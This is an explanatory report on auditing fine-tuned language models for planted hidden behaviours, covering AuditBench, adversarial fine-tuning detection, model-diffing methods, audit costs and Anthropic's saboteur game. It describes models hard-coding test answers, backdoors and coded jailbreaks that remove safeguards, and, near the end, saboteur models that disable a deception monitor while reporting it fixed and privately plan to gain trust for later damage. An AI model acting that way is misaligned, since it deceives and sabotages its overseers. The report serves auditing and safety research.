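The third reason is that the agent can have the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour is to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. On that target, sparse autoencoders showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue if one already knows the answer. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding, but never gave the target an impossible problem. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a target that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent reported sycophancy and the run failed.

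A scaffold can compensate for an agent that makes too few attempts, and better filtering can remove some of the noise, but the last of the three causes depends more on the agent's own reasoning. The agent had to choose from every behaviour it could imagine, while the judge model already knew the behaviour and only had to recognise evidence for it.

### What the score does not measure

All 56 targets have a planted behaviour, and the agent's instructions say so. They also say to keep looking even after it is sure of its answer, and to finish with close to ten guesses if the evidence supports that many. A run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a complete success.

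AuditBench gives no false positive rate, because the researchers did not run the agent on a harmless model and the agent cannot return a verdict of "clean". It would probably list suspected behaviours even for the original Llama model if given the same instructions. The detection rate is also generous, because the agent can give ten answers and would do worse if it had to give only one.

Some successes may be lucky guesses. Chatbots are often suspected of flattery and self-promotion, so an agent could include these in its ten guesses for almost any target. Only tests on harmless models could show how often this happens, but a control experiment by Prasanna and colleagues gives some indication. They pressed a Llama model with no planted behaviour to name its hidden goal. About the emotional-bond behaviour, 9 per cent of its answers were a match, and 6.5 per cent matched self-promotion. After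 they trained the model on the outputs of another harmless model, both figures peaked at 16.5 per cent, while the rate for each of the other 12 behaviours never exceeded 1.5 per cent. The two behaviours that a harmless model is most likely to report falsely are thus among those that AuditBench's agent finds most reliably by chatting.

The benchmark also gives the agent some help that a real auditor would not have. The auxiliary model behind the scaffolded tools is told that the planted behaviour is not toxic and relates to general worries about AI safety, which narrows the range of prompts it has to try. The targets may also be unusually easy to interpret, since each was trained briefly on one behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small and interpretable part of a model. A tendency that developed gradually over long training could be spread across more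 of the model.

In another respect the score is too strict, because it gives no credit for real faults that nobody planted. The original Llama model has faults that the researchers did not remove, and the agent may report these correctly. The KTO models also had a real fault: they wrote the user's next message in a fifth of the scanned transcripts. The agent would have received no credit for reporting this, since its instructions exclude formatting artefacts.

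### Later results on the same models

No one appears to have published a run of AuditBench with an auditing model stronger than Haiku 4.5, even though much stronger models are now available. A stronger auditor would probably use its tools more and interpret clues better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the advantage of scaffolding to shrink as agents improve. It might help less with a transcript model trained with KTO, where the tools provide little useful evidence. Until a stronger auditor is tested, the low scores on the hardest class are evidence of what a weak agent can do in a short investigation, not of a limit on auditing agents in general.

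The highest later score comes from a new tool used with the benchmark's standard agent. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter on several hundred derivatives of the same Llama model, each with a known behaviour. Adding the adapter to another derivative makes that model describe what it has learned. An agent with this tool succeeded in 59 per cent of runs, against 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best of the earlier white-box tools. These figures are not directly comparable with the 58.0 per cent for scaffolded text completion, because they come from a different version of the benchmark.

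The adapter changes the target's weights, so it is itself a white-box tool, and its success supports the view that the earlier white-box tools were a poor sample. Shenoy and colleagues report a high false positive rate, because the adapter tends to describe behaviours like those in its training set when a model does not have them. AuditBench cannot penalise this weakness, because an agent has ten guesses and can use several of them on false positives.

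An auditing tool can also identify a model's behaviours without finding the objective behind them. Shenoy and colleagues tried the adapter on a Llama-based copy of the target model from Anthropic's first auditing game. The adapter described 16 of the 52 behaviours but never the objective of pleasing reward models.

Two papers from November 2026 deal with the hardest class more directly, though both use the smaller targets that Sheshadri and colleagues made from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) improved on the introspection adapter by adding training models made by averaging the weights of existing ones. They measured, without an auditing agent, how often a target described itself correctly. On transcript models with KTO, the rate rose by 7.3 points to about 24 per cent, a relative improvement of 44 per cent. On document models with KTO, it barely changed and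 stayed below 9 per cent.

This order of difficulty differs from that in AuditBench's newest results, where document models with KTO are easier than transcript models with KTO. Boëlle and colleagues suggest that document models with KTO are too unlike the models they used for training. A class of target can evidently be hard for one method and not for another, so auditors have reason to combine methods that work differently.

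In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained each target model on 200 blatant examples of a behaviour related to the planted one, letting only a small fraction of an adapter's weights change. A model that already has the tendency should learn the related behaviour more readily than one that does not. They tested the method on seven transcript models with KTO, chosen because these models clearly showed their planted behaviour. With 10 to 20 per cent of the adapter's weights free to change, the method distinguished all seven from the unmodified Qwen model.

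This is good evidence that even the hardest targets carry a detectable trace of what they learned, at least when the behaviour is strong enough to pass the initial check. But the auditor has to supply examples close to the hidden behaviour, and AuditBench's agent often failed to guess the right subject. The method may be useful for confirming a suspicion, but Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. None of the later results shows that an agent given no hint of what to look for succeeds more often on transcript models with KTO.

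## Auditing a derivative by comparing it with its parent

The agent in AuditBench received one model and no clue to what was wrong with it. An auditor of a derivative may also have the parent model and the data the developer used to turn it into the derivative. The parent and the derivative share most of their knowledge, skills and habits. If the auditor has good reason to think the parent is harmless, they can set these aside and examine only what the later training changed.

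A company that sells fine-tuning has everything it needs to audit a derivative by comparing it with its parent. OpenAI, for example, has let customers upload training examples and use a private derivative of one of its models. Some customers could use this to remove a model's safeguards. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an agent to audit each of these derivatives before the customer can use it. This is the closest test so far of auditing every derivative.

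### An audit for every fine-tuning job

The researchers made eight harmful derivatives and five benign ones from OpenAI's GPT models. The harmful ones reproduce other researchers' published attacks. Two stop refusing dangerous requests when given a particular standing instruction, and two exchange harmful messages in code. One was trained on a few harmful examples mixed in with many ordinary ones. Another became broadly misaligned after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, and a variant of it misbehaves only after a secret trigger. The last learned its faults from a misaligned teacher model.

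Content filters miss these training sets because almost every example looks harmless by itself. Standard safety tests of the finished model also miss most of the attacks. For example, the coded models refuse a dangerous question asked in plain English but answer it when it is asked in code. An auditor therefore has to work out how the attacker would talk to the model.

The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could use the following tools:

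- It could read training examples one at a time, or have another model summarise the whole dataset.
- It could send the same question to the parent and the derivative and compare their answers.
- It could run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to what it had found in the data, for instance by adding a suspected trigger.
- It could write and run short programs, mostly to encode and decode messages.

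In one audit, the agent read three coded examples, worked out the code and used it to ask both models a dangerous question. The parent was confused by the message, but the derivative replied in code with a harmful answer, which the agent decoded.

At the end of each audit, the agent gave the derivative a risk score from 0 to 10. The company would choose a threshold and block every model whose score reached it. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but lets more harmful models through. The researchers ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones per set.

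| What the agent could use | Detection rate with no false positives | At a 1% false positive rate | At a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
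| All of these, with summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Super-agent with training data and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

Access to the training data made the biggest difference. An agent that could question both the derivative and its parent but couldn't see the data detected almost nothing, because it had no way of knowing which code or trigger to try.

The headline detection rate is 56.2 per cent at a 1 per cent false positive rate, but with only 100 audits of benign models, 1 per cent is a single false alarm. If the company accepts no false alarms, the detection rate with the same tools falls to 6.2 per cent. This is probably because the agent gave one benign model a 9. It also gave a 9 in about half of the audits of harmful models, and rarely gave a 10. Taking away the agent's ability to run code cut the detection rate from 56.2 to 4.2 per cent at a 1 per cent false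 positive rate, but hardly changed it at a 5 per cent rate. The 5 per cent threshold is therefore a more reliable measure of how well the agent separates harmful from benign models, though a company that audits thousands of derivatives could not tolerate so many false alarms.

The super-agent's advantage over a single agent is larger at stricter thresholds. It drew on ten single audits, which cost about a dollar each, and could investigate further before giving its own score. With only the training data and questions, it detected 49.4 per cent of harmful models with no false positives, compared with 5.6 per cent for a single agent. The gap narrows to about 15 points at a 5 per cent false positive rate. Pooling the audits evidently helped mainly by removing the stray high scores that single agents gave to benign models.

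### Which models the agent missed and which it wrongly flagged

With all the tools and a threshold of 9, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least once. It did worst on the model with a misaligned teacher. In this kind of attack, the student picks up the teacher's disposition from data that do not mention it, which researchers call subliminal learning, so the agent had nothing suspicious to find in the data. When it did flag this model, it was often by luck, because the wording of the training prompts resembled a known jailbreak.

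The agent also struggled with the harder of the two codes, which required it to keep track of word order over a long message. It usually missed the few harmful examples hidden among ordinary ones until it could get a summary of the whole dataset. But it gave the model with a secret trigger some of its highest scores. Egler and colleagues suggest that Claude's training data probably included descriptions of such "sleeper agents". If so, the agent may do worse on an attack that nobody has described yet.

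Some of the agent's false alarms were partly correct. One benign derivative was trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, and occasionally failed to refuse a harmful request, though its answers were barely coherent. Another was trained to write insecure code for teaching purposes, a skill someone could misuse. Even ordinary training in following instructions can weaken a model's safeguards. The agent also gave high scores to a derivative trained on data about proteins and disease, because it flagged the data as containing false medical information.

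These cases reveal a problem with how the test defines a false positive, because it counts a model as benign if its maker meant no harm, while the agent judges what the model will do. Flagging the Kashmiri model is a mistake for a company that wants to ban malicious customers, but it may be useful to someone who wants to know which derivatives are unsafe. Egler and colleagues also acknowledge that a skilled auditor can jailbreak an ordinary model and then report it as dangerous.

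The choice of auditing model affects this balance. With training data and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6 per cent at a 1 per cent false positive rate, close to Claude's 20.3 per cent. Qwen 2.5 72B rarely flagged benign models but could not bring out the harmful behaviour in the others. All three are now old models, and a current one would probably be better at both bringing out harmful behaviour and avoiding false positives.

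### Reading the change from activations

An auditor without the training data can look for traces of it in the derivative. Model diffing compares a derivative with its parent to study what training changed. The comparison can use the models' internal activations, predictions, weights or answers.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations in four steps.

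1. They ran the parent and the derivative on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, which had nothing to do with the derivative's training.
2. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the parent's activations in the middle layer from the derivative's, and averaged the result over all the texts.
3. They translated this average difference into words that it resembles. They also added a magnified copy of it to the derivative's activations while the derivative answered 20 everyday requests, which exaggerated whatever the training had changed.
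4. They gave the words and answers to an agent running on GPT-5, which could send a few questions to both models before describing what the derivative had learned.

One derivative had acquired a strong preference for cats. When the researchers magnified the difference between it and its parent and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

The test covered 33 derivatives. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat lover. With the activation differences and up to five questions, the agent identified the broad objective of 91 per cent of them. With the differences but no questions, it identified 82 per cent. An agent that could ask 50 questions but did not have the differences identified 39 per cent.

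"Broad" is a lenient standard, however. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the agent passed if it named baking as the topic, but an auditor would still have to find out whether anything was wrong with the model. The agent gave a detailed and mostly correct description of only 30 per cent of the derivatives, compared with 1 per cent for the agent without the differences.

### Reading the change from predictions

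A language model writes by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then choosing a token. Fine-tuning can make a token more likely without making it likely enough to appear in an ordinary answer. An auditor who can see these probabilities, or the raw scores behind them, may notice the change anyway.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for the tokens that the derivative's training favoured. It suggests running the parent and the derivative on 1,000 passages of ordinary text and looking at 30 positions in each. At each of these positions, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most from parent to derivative. It then returns the tokens that appear on the most lists.

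The researchers tried this on the Llama copy of the target from Anthropic's first auditing game, the model with 52 invented reward-model errors. The top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language), "atomic" and "decimal", with several forms of "AI" near the top of the list. The tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 behaviours, although the model had been trained to conceal them. When the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, the list also included colours, which matches the model's behaviour of adding colour words to answers in Spanish. A list like this gives an auditor good places to start, but someone still has to guess that "chocolate" means the model puts chocolate in every recipe, and that all the items have a common cause.

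Contrastive decoding goes a step further and produces whole passages. At each step, the auditor scores each possible next token with this formula:

score = (1 + β) × log(probability in derivative) − β × log(probability in parent)

The number β sets how strongly to exaggerate the difference. With β = 1, the formula amounts to squaring the derivative's probability and dividing by the parent's. Suppose both models give "the" a probability of 20 per cent, while "cake" has 3 per cent in the derivative and 0.1 per cent in the parent. The formula gives 0.2 for "the" and 0.9 for "cake". The derivative alone would produce "the" nearly seven times as often as "cake", but contrastive decoding makes "cake" more than four times as likely as "the".

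In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) combined this formula with nearly empty openings such as "The" or "In", and turned off the usual chat formatting. They tested it on the 20 false-fact derivatives that Minder and colleagues had used. On 16 of them, the method recovered enough specific names, numbers or other details to score at least 4 out of 5 on average. The activation method averaged 2.42 on the same scale and took about 48 minutes per model, compared with 17 seconds for contrastive decoding. Three of the four lower scores were on the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, and different settings improved the results there.

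The passages also mentioned Dr Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert nobody had meant to teach the models about. She appeared in derivatives on all five subjects, as a baking researcher in one and a chemist in another, because the language model that wrote the training documents kept reusing her name. Finding her is impressive evidence that the method can recover details of the training data from the derivative, but it also means that an auditor may spend time on a detail that doesn't affect how the model behaves.

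*AuditBench* is a harder test because its models learned to conceal their behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML, 2026) tried a form of contrastive decoding on all 56 models and found that it performed about as well as a method based on the weights. Contrastive decoding also worked when the parent was replaced by a model given a safety prompt.

### Reading the change from weights

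For the weight method, the auditor subtracts each of the parent's weight matrices from the derivative's. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then writes the difference as a sum of simple parts, in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern, v, in a layer's input and adds another pattern, u, to the layer's output. The number σ measures the strength of this effect. The auditor keeps only the part of each matrix with the largest σ and adds it to the parent. The resulting model has only the main direction of the change.

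*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* explains why this might help. In the AuditBench model the researchers examined most closely, one part of each weight difference was usually much larger than the rest. They guessed that the largest part held the planted behaviour and the smaller parts held the effects of later training to conceal it. If so, discarding the smaller parts would leave a model that confesses. They admit there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate the two so neatly.

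Each simplified model received 15 general questions about unusual traits, and GPT-5 made ten guesses from the answers. With its full weights, the target that flatters Anthropic researchers gave a bland answer about hedging too much. After simplification, its answer was that it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations.

The method succeeded on 85 to 98 per cent of document models but only 18 to 38 per cent of transcript models, where it did no better than existing tools. It relies on models describing their own behaviour, which the transcript models never learned to do. It also did badly on the model with 52 behaviours. Keeping one part of each difference revealed none of the behaviours, and keeping two or three parts revealed three. With three parts, GPT-5 also began to suggest that reward models might be involved. All of these targets were made with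 adapters, which restrict the change to a few directions, and the researchers do not know whether the method works as well after full fine-tuning.

Weight differences may be especially useful against backdoors, which are behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. An auditor who does not know the trigger could question such a model for a long time and see nothing unusual. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) converted the main directions of the weight difference into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the backdoor's behaviour was among the first ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise it in the lists from every layer.

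Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoored model. The control saw the same prompts, including the trigger, but learned to answer them normally. Two apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so the comparison had detected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. According to the researchers, nobody had previously tested model-diffing methods with such controls, and some earlier successes may also have detected only the fine-tuning. They also found that a developer who anticipates a particular comparison method can hide a backdoor from it, and that no single method withstood every such attempt.

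### Comparing answers

The simplest comparison needs only the models' ordinary answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped similar descriptions. The language model then summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "one model uses more tables", and a judge model checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. This method worked about as well as a more complicated one that uses sparse autoencoders to compare the answers.

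One derivative had been trained on risky financial advice. The method correctly reported that the model gave unethical or dangerous advice. When the judge saw this difference, it was always in the right model, but it appeared on only 3.4 per cent of prompts. Another derivative had learned to assume that its user was a woman. The method missed this and instead reported a real side effect of the training, that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed. The researchers later found that the assumption never appeared in the answers, so comparing them could not have revealed it.

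A fixed set of prompts limits what this kind of comparison can find. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that chooses its own prompts. It starts by assuming the two models are identical, questions both for up to ten turns, and can report that it found no difference. It seldom reported a difference between identical models. When the researchers planted subtle changes, such as a different indentation style in Python code, the agent almost always did better than a similar agent that saw only one model. It was better at identifying a change than at working out when the change occurred.

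The agent still missed the assumption about the user's gender. It also produced many findings that were true but of no concern. For example, when it compared Gemini 3 Flash with its predecessor, it noticed that the newer model repeatedly named heroes "Elias Thorne". An auditor has to decide whether differences are real and which ones matter. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test apparent differences statistically, because false positives are a serious problem when the changes are small.

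### Why narrow training is easy to read

Most of the derivatives in these tests learned one thing from a large set of similar examples. Minder and colleagues argue that this makes them unrealistically easy to interpret. If every training example is about baking, the derivative can predict the examples better by always favouring baking, whatever the text is about. When the researchers removed the average activation difference between derivative and parent, the derivatives got worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

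The traces faded when the training data were more varied. Adding even one piece of ordinary web text for every ten false-fact documents weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5, which roughly means that it named the topic. The added text also weakened the false beliefs in one small Llama model. The beliefs held up better in the other two models, so a derivative can lose much of the trace while keeping much of what it learned.

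Methods based on predictions may work better when the training documents are diluted with ordinary text. Kocher and colleagues tested mixtures with up to twice as much ordinary text as documents, and their prediction-based method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every level. But broad training is harder to detect than diluted training. When Minder and colleagues examined the kind of fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, they found few or no traces of it.

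This suggests that comparing a derivative with its parent will work best on the many small fine-tunes that specialise in one subject. It will probably work less well on a general assistant trained on a wide mixture of data, and such an assistant may well have more users.

### Objectives that parent and derivative share

Comparing a derivative with its parent cannot reveal a hidden objective that the derivative inherited unchanged, because the comparison shows only how the two models differ. Egler and colleagues explicitly assume that the parent is harmless, and Petrowitsch and colleagues make the same assumption. This may be reasonable for a company that has already audited its own model carefully, but someone who downloads the fourth or fifth model in a line of strangers' fine-tunes has much less reason to believe it.

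If a hidden objective enters a lineage in the second generation, comparing that model with the root could reveal it. If that audit misses the objective, comparing each later model with its parent will not reveal it either, because both models in every pair have it. This is clearest for a quantised copy, which differs from its parent only by rounding errors.

An auditor can try to avoid this by comparing a derivative with an earlier ancestor. The difference then includes everything that changed since that ancestor, which could make any one objective harder to see. In a mildly encouraging experiment, Minder and colleagues compared false-fact derivatives with the raw language model used to make their chatbot parent, so the difference also included all of the chatbot training. The agent did about as well as before. But the false facts came last in the training, and the researchers concluded that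 late, narrow training dominates the difference. An older objective might therefore be hard to see.

Comparing a derivative with an ancestor does not help if the root model already had the objective. The auditor then needs to compare it with models from outside the lineage. Anthropic has extended model diffing beyond pairs of parent and derivative, and *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) presents a way to compare a model with several unrelated ones at once.

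They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of four models from different companies, which produced an "atlas" of 65,536 features that describe what happens inside all four. To audit a new model, they kept the atlas fixed and fitted only a translation from its features to the new model's activations. They then trained another autoencoder on the part of the activations that the translation could not reproduce, to find out what the original four models did not explain.

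The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models outside the panel, Mistral and Qwen. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert brand, an ancient theory of planetary motion and the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, the highest-ranked feature in the remainder matched the planted objective. Suppressing such features stopped the behaviour completely and did not affect the controls. The researchers compared this approach with two more conventional methods on Mistral, and both of those methods failed.

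Among the remaining features, they also found some in Qwen that nobody had planted. These were for political text about emergency powers, restrictions on the media during unrest, and law and order. Strengthening or weakening them changed how Qwen wrote about such subjects. Comparing Qwen with one of its fine-tunes would probably not have revealed these features, because both models would have them.

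Wu and Che describe this as a difference from their panel, not a fault in Qwen. Any company's model will differ from its competitors' in many harmless ways. The method also has a version of the same blind spot, because an objective shared by the panel and the target would become part of the atlas. If several companies' training methods produce the same tendency, comparing their models will not expose it.

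### What access each comparison needs

Each method requires something that an auditor of a particular derivative may not have.

| Method | Access to the derivative | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Egler and colleagues' agent | Answers and training data | The parent's answers |
| Activation differences | Internal activations | The parent's activations |
| Weight differences | Weights | The parent's weights, in the same arrangement |
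| Diff Mining and contrastive decoding | Probabilities or scores for every token | The same from the parent, ideally with the same vocabulary |
| Comparing answers | Answers | Answers from any other model |
| Reference atlas | Internal activations | Activations from a panel of other models |

The company that hosts a fine-tuning service can use any of these methods. An outsider checking a derivative on that service can usually get only the derivative's answers, and perhaps the parent's.

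The situation is almost reversed for public models. Anyone can download the weights of an open derivative, but the training data are often missing, and the agent in Egler and colleagues' test detected little without that data. The auditor may not know the parent either, unless the uploader declared it or the auditor can identify it from the weights. Even a known parent may no longer be available, or may never have been public.

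When a model was made by merging or distillation, the auditor also has to choose which model to compare it with. An objective that a merged model got from one parent should show up in a comparison with another parent that lacks it. A distilled student may have started with one model's weights and learned its behaviour from another. Comparing the student with its teacher will not show a fault it learned from the teacher as a difference, because both models have it, but comparing it with the model that supplied its weights could.

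## What an audit costs in compute and in human review

The methods for comparing a derivative with its parent differ in price as well as in the access they need. The cost of one audit has four parts:

cost of one audit = auditor's tokens + running the target + white-box tools + human review

The first part depends mainly on how long the audit lasts. Companies that sell access to a language model charge one price for each token it reads and a higher price for each token it writes. An auditing agent reads far more than it writes, because the model keeps no memory between turns and the program has to send it the whole conversation again each time. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 on the first turn and 24,000 on the 24th, which makes 300,000 in all. For n turns that each add k tokens:

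tokens read = k × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

Doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the amount of text the agent has to process. Many companies charge less for text their servers have just processed, so the bill grows more slowly than the amount of text. A long investigation still costs more per turn than a short one.

The cost of running the target depends on who hosts it. If a company hosts it, the auditor pays for its answers by the token. If the target is an open derivative, the auditor usually has to download the weights and load them onto a machine. Hugging Face reports that the median open model people downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, while the mean was 20.8 billion. At two bytes per weight, a model of the median size takes up 0.8 gigabytes and runs on a laptop, while one of the mean size takes up about 42 gigabytes and needs specialised hardware. Adapters of the same parent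 cost less to audit in bulk, because the auditor can load the parent once and swap the small sets of extra weights.

White-box tools vary even more in cost. On the derivatives that had learned false facts, contrastive decoding took 17 seconds per model and the comparison of activations took 48 minutes. If a suitable machine rents for $3 an hour, contrastive decoding costs about 1.4 cents per model and comparing activations costs $2.40. Although it cost less, contrastive decoding recovered more detail in that test.

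Human review is the time a person spends reading the results and deciding what they mean. People need to do other work, such as building the tools and writing seed instructions, only once, so the time it takes per model shrinks as the number of audits grows. Anthropic, for instance, can reuse its 1,150 or so handwritten scenarios on each new model. Review time doesn't shrink like this, because every model produces its own findings.

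### What a dollar buys

Egler and colleagues report that an average audit in their fine-tuning experiment took about 24 turns and several minutes, and cost about $1. The formula gives a similar cost of $1.01, assuming 1,000 new tokens per turn, 300 of them written by the agent, at Anthropic's list prices for Claude Sonnet 4 ($3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written). The fine-tunes cost $120 on average, so the audit added less than 1 per cent.

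A dollar covered a basic audit, in which the agent could read training examples and question both models. That agent detected about a fifth of the harmful derivatives at a 1 per cent false positive rate. The agent with every tool detected more than half, but its audits took longer and cost more. Egler and colleagues do not say how much more, though their description of the tools shows what would add to the cost. The agent runs the benchmark of 330 harmful requests on both the parent and the derivative, so one comparison requires 660 answers, and a judge has to label each of them. The tool that summarises the training data has Claude 3 Haiku, an older and cheaper model, read the entire dataset in blocks of 100 examples. Its cost therefore grows with the size of the dataset, whereas the cost of reading a few dozen examples does not.

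A pooled audit requires ten single audits, followed by a final audit by the super-agent. If the final audit costs the same as each of the others, the total is $11, but the final one probably costs more because the super-agent has to read all ten transcripts first. With no false positives allowed, the pooled audit caught almost nine times as many harmful derivatives as a single audit, for at least 11 times the price.

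Even at $11, an audit costs only 9 per cent of the average price of the fine-tunes, and a company that sells fine-tuning could add that to the customer's bill. But uploading to a public repository is free, and someone who trains a small adapter at home may spend less than $11 on the whole project, so somebody else would have to pay for the audit.

The audits that laboratories use before releasing a model are much larger. Anthropic puts each new model through 2,300 sessions. If the auditor, target and judge together produce 10,000 tokens per session, that comes to 23 million tokens per model. 凤凰网 gives list prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At those prices, the output alone would cost about $100 per audited model with GLM-5.2 or $1,150 with Fable 5. By this rough estimate, an audit on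 Anthropic's scale costs at least a hundred times as much as the dollar audit.

According to Mozilla figures in Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026), the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-4 fell over 36 months from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and an auditor would want a better model. Fable 5's output costs more than three times as much as Sonnet 4's did, so a company that insists on auditing with the strongest model it can buy may pay more per token than Egler and colleagues did in 2025.

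Buyers have also responded to lower prices by using more tokens. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, compared a week in early January 2026 with one in mid-November. UA.News' *Amazon推出开放权重AI模型，Nvidia将扩展产品线* reports that the average price of a token had fallen by 83 per cent, but customers used 44 times as many tokens and spent 7.6 times as much. Auditors may well do the same, since cheap tokens make it sensible to run ten audits instead of one, or to let the agent continue for another hundred turns. This should improve the audits, but total spending on them may not fall.

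### Five derivatives and one human auditor

One of the few measurements of human review comes from a saboteur game at Anthropic in January 2026. Anthropic uses its own models to write research code, generate training data and monitor other AI agents, so a model acting as a saboteur would have many opportunities to harm the company. Anthropic had argued that its models were not doing this, citing its pre-release audits as evidence. Treutlein and colleagues ran the game to find out whether such an audit would catch a saboteur.

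They made five derivatives of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first was a harmless model fine-tuned to know about Anthropic's internal work, and they made the other four from it. Three of those were saboteurs. The fourth was also harmless, and was trained on documents based on Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

To train a saboteur, the researchers told a model to sabotage Anthropic's work and let it plan in private before it answered. They then deleted the instruction and the planning and trained the saboteur on the rest of the conversation. For two saboteurs, the original model was told to be subtle, and for the third it was told to do as much damage as possible. The researchers also trained one of the subtle saboteurs on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically. They did not train any of the three to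 hide from an audit.

In one test, the most destructive saboteur had to repair a crashing monitor that checked AI outputs for signs of deception. It changed the monitor's functions to return empty lists, then said it had fixed the monitor. But the saboteurs mostly behaved normally on work unrelated to Anthropic. The two subtle ones committed blatant sabotage in less than 1 per cent of tests based on ordinary customers' coding sessions.

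The audit was a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs, or at most 24 minutes per model on average. Treutlein and colleagues do not say whether the 2,100 transcripts were for each model or for all five, but he could not have read them all either way. He had less than a second per transcript if the figure is per model, and about three and a half seconds if it is the total.

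Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 per cent for each of the two harmless models. He still had concerns about the harmless models. One of them, acting as a monitor, had written a plainly false and misleading report, and Bowman found other warning signs that he would have followed up in a real audit. He needed no more than 24 minutes to classify each model, but he would have needed longer to determine what was wrong with the harmless ones.

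The agent did much worse alone. Its overall report and average scores exposed the most destructive saboteur but neither of the subtle ones.

### How the evidence got lost

The agent's transcripts already contained clear acts of sabotage by both subtle saboteurs, and passages in which they stated their intention. The summaries and scores of individual transcripts were also nearly always right. The evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of these results into one report and one set of averages. The report left out the incriminating summaries, and the high scores were too few to raise the averages noticeably.

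A made-up example shows how little a few bad conversations can affect an average. Suppose a judge scores conversations from 1 to 10, and a model's ordinary conversations average 2. If 1 per cent of a saboteur's conversations score 9 and the rest are ordinary, its average rises by only 0.01 × (9 − 2), or 0.07. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.06 between two identical models with 2,100 conversations each, so comparing averages would not reliably identify the saboteur.

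Running more conversations would reduce the random error, but it would not remove real differences between harmless models. Those differences were the main difficulty in the saboteur game. Both harmless derivatives behaved erratically and had significantly higher misalignment scores than the version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic sells. The subtle saboteurs' scores were similar to those of the harmless derivatives. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the harmless derivatives had behaved as well as the version Anthropic sells, all three saboteurs would have been easy to identify from their scores.

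An auditor of derivatives will often face this problem, because even harmless fine-tuning can make a model less predictable. The original commercial model is then a poor baseline. Flagging every derivative that scored worse than the commercial Sonnet 4.5 would have caught the three sabotaging models, but also both harmless ones. A set of harmless derivatives with similar training would be a fairer baseline, but an auditor seldom has one for a model that someone else trained.

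Bowman read the highest-scoring transcripts instead of relying on averages. The score for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" was especially useful, although it does not measure sabotage directly. Some of the evidence would have been easy to overlook. In one conversation, a subtle saboteur rightly refused an employee's unauthorised demand to deploy another model, but in its private reasoning it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether refusing would earn it the trust to do more damage later. Reading only selected transcripts can also miss evidence. When given the words "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to insert backdoors, but Bowman did not come across that transcript in his two hours.

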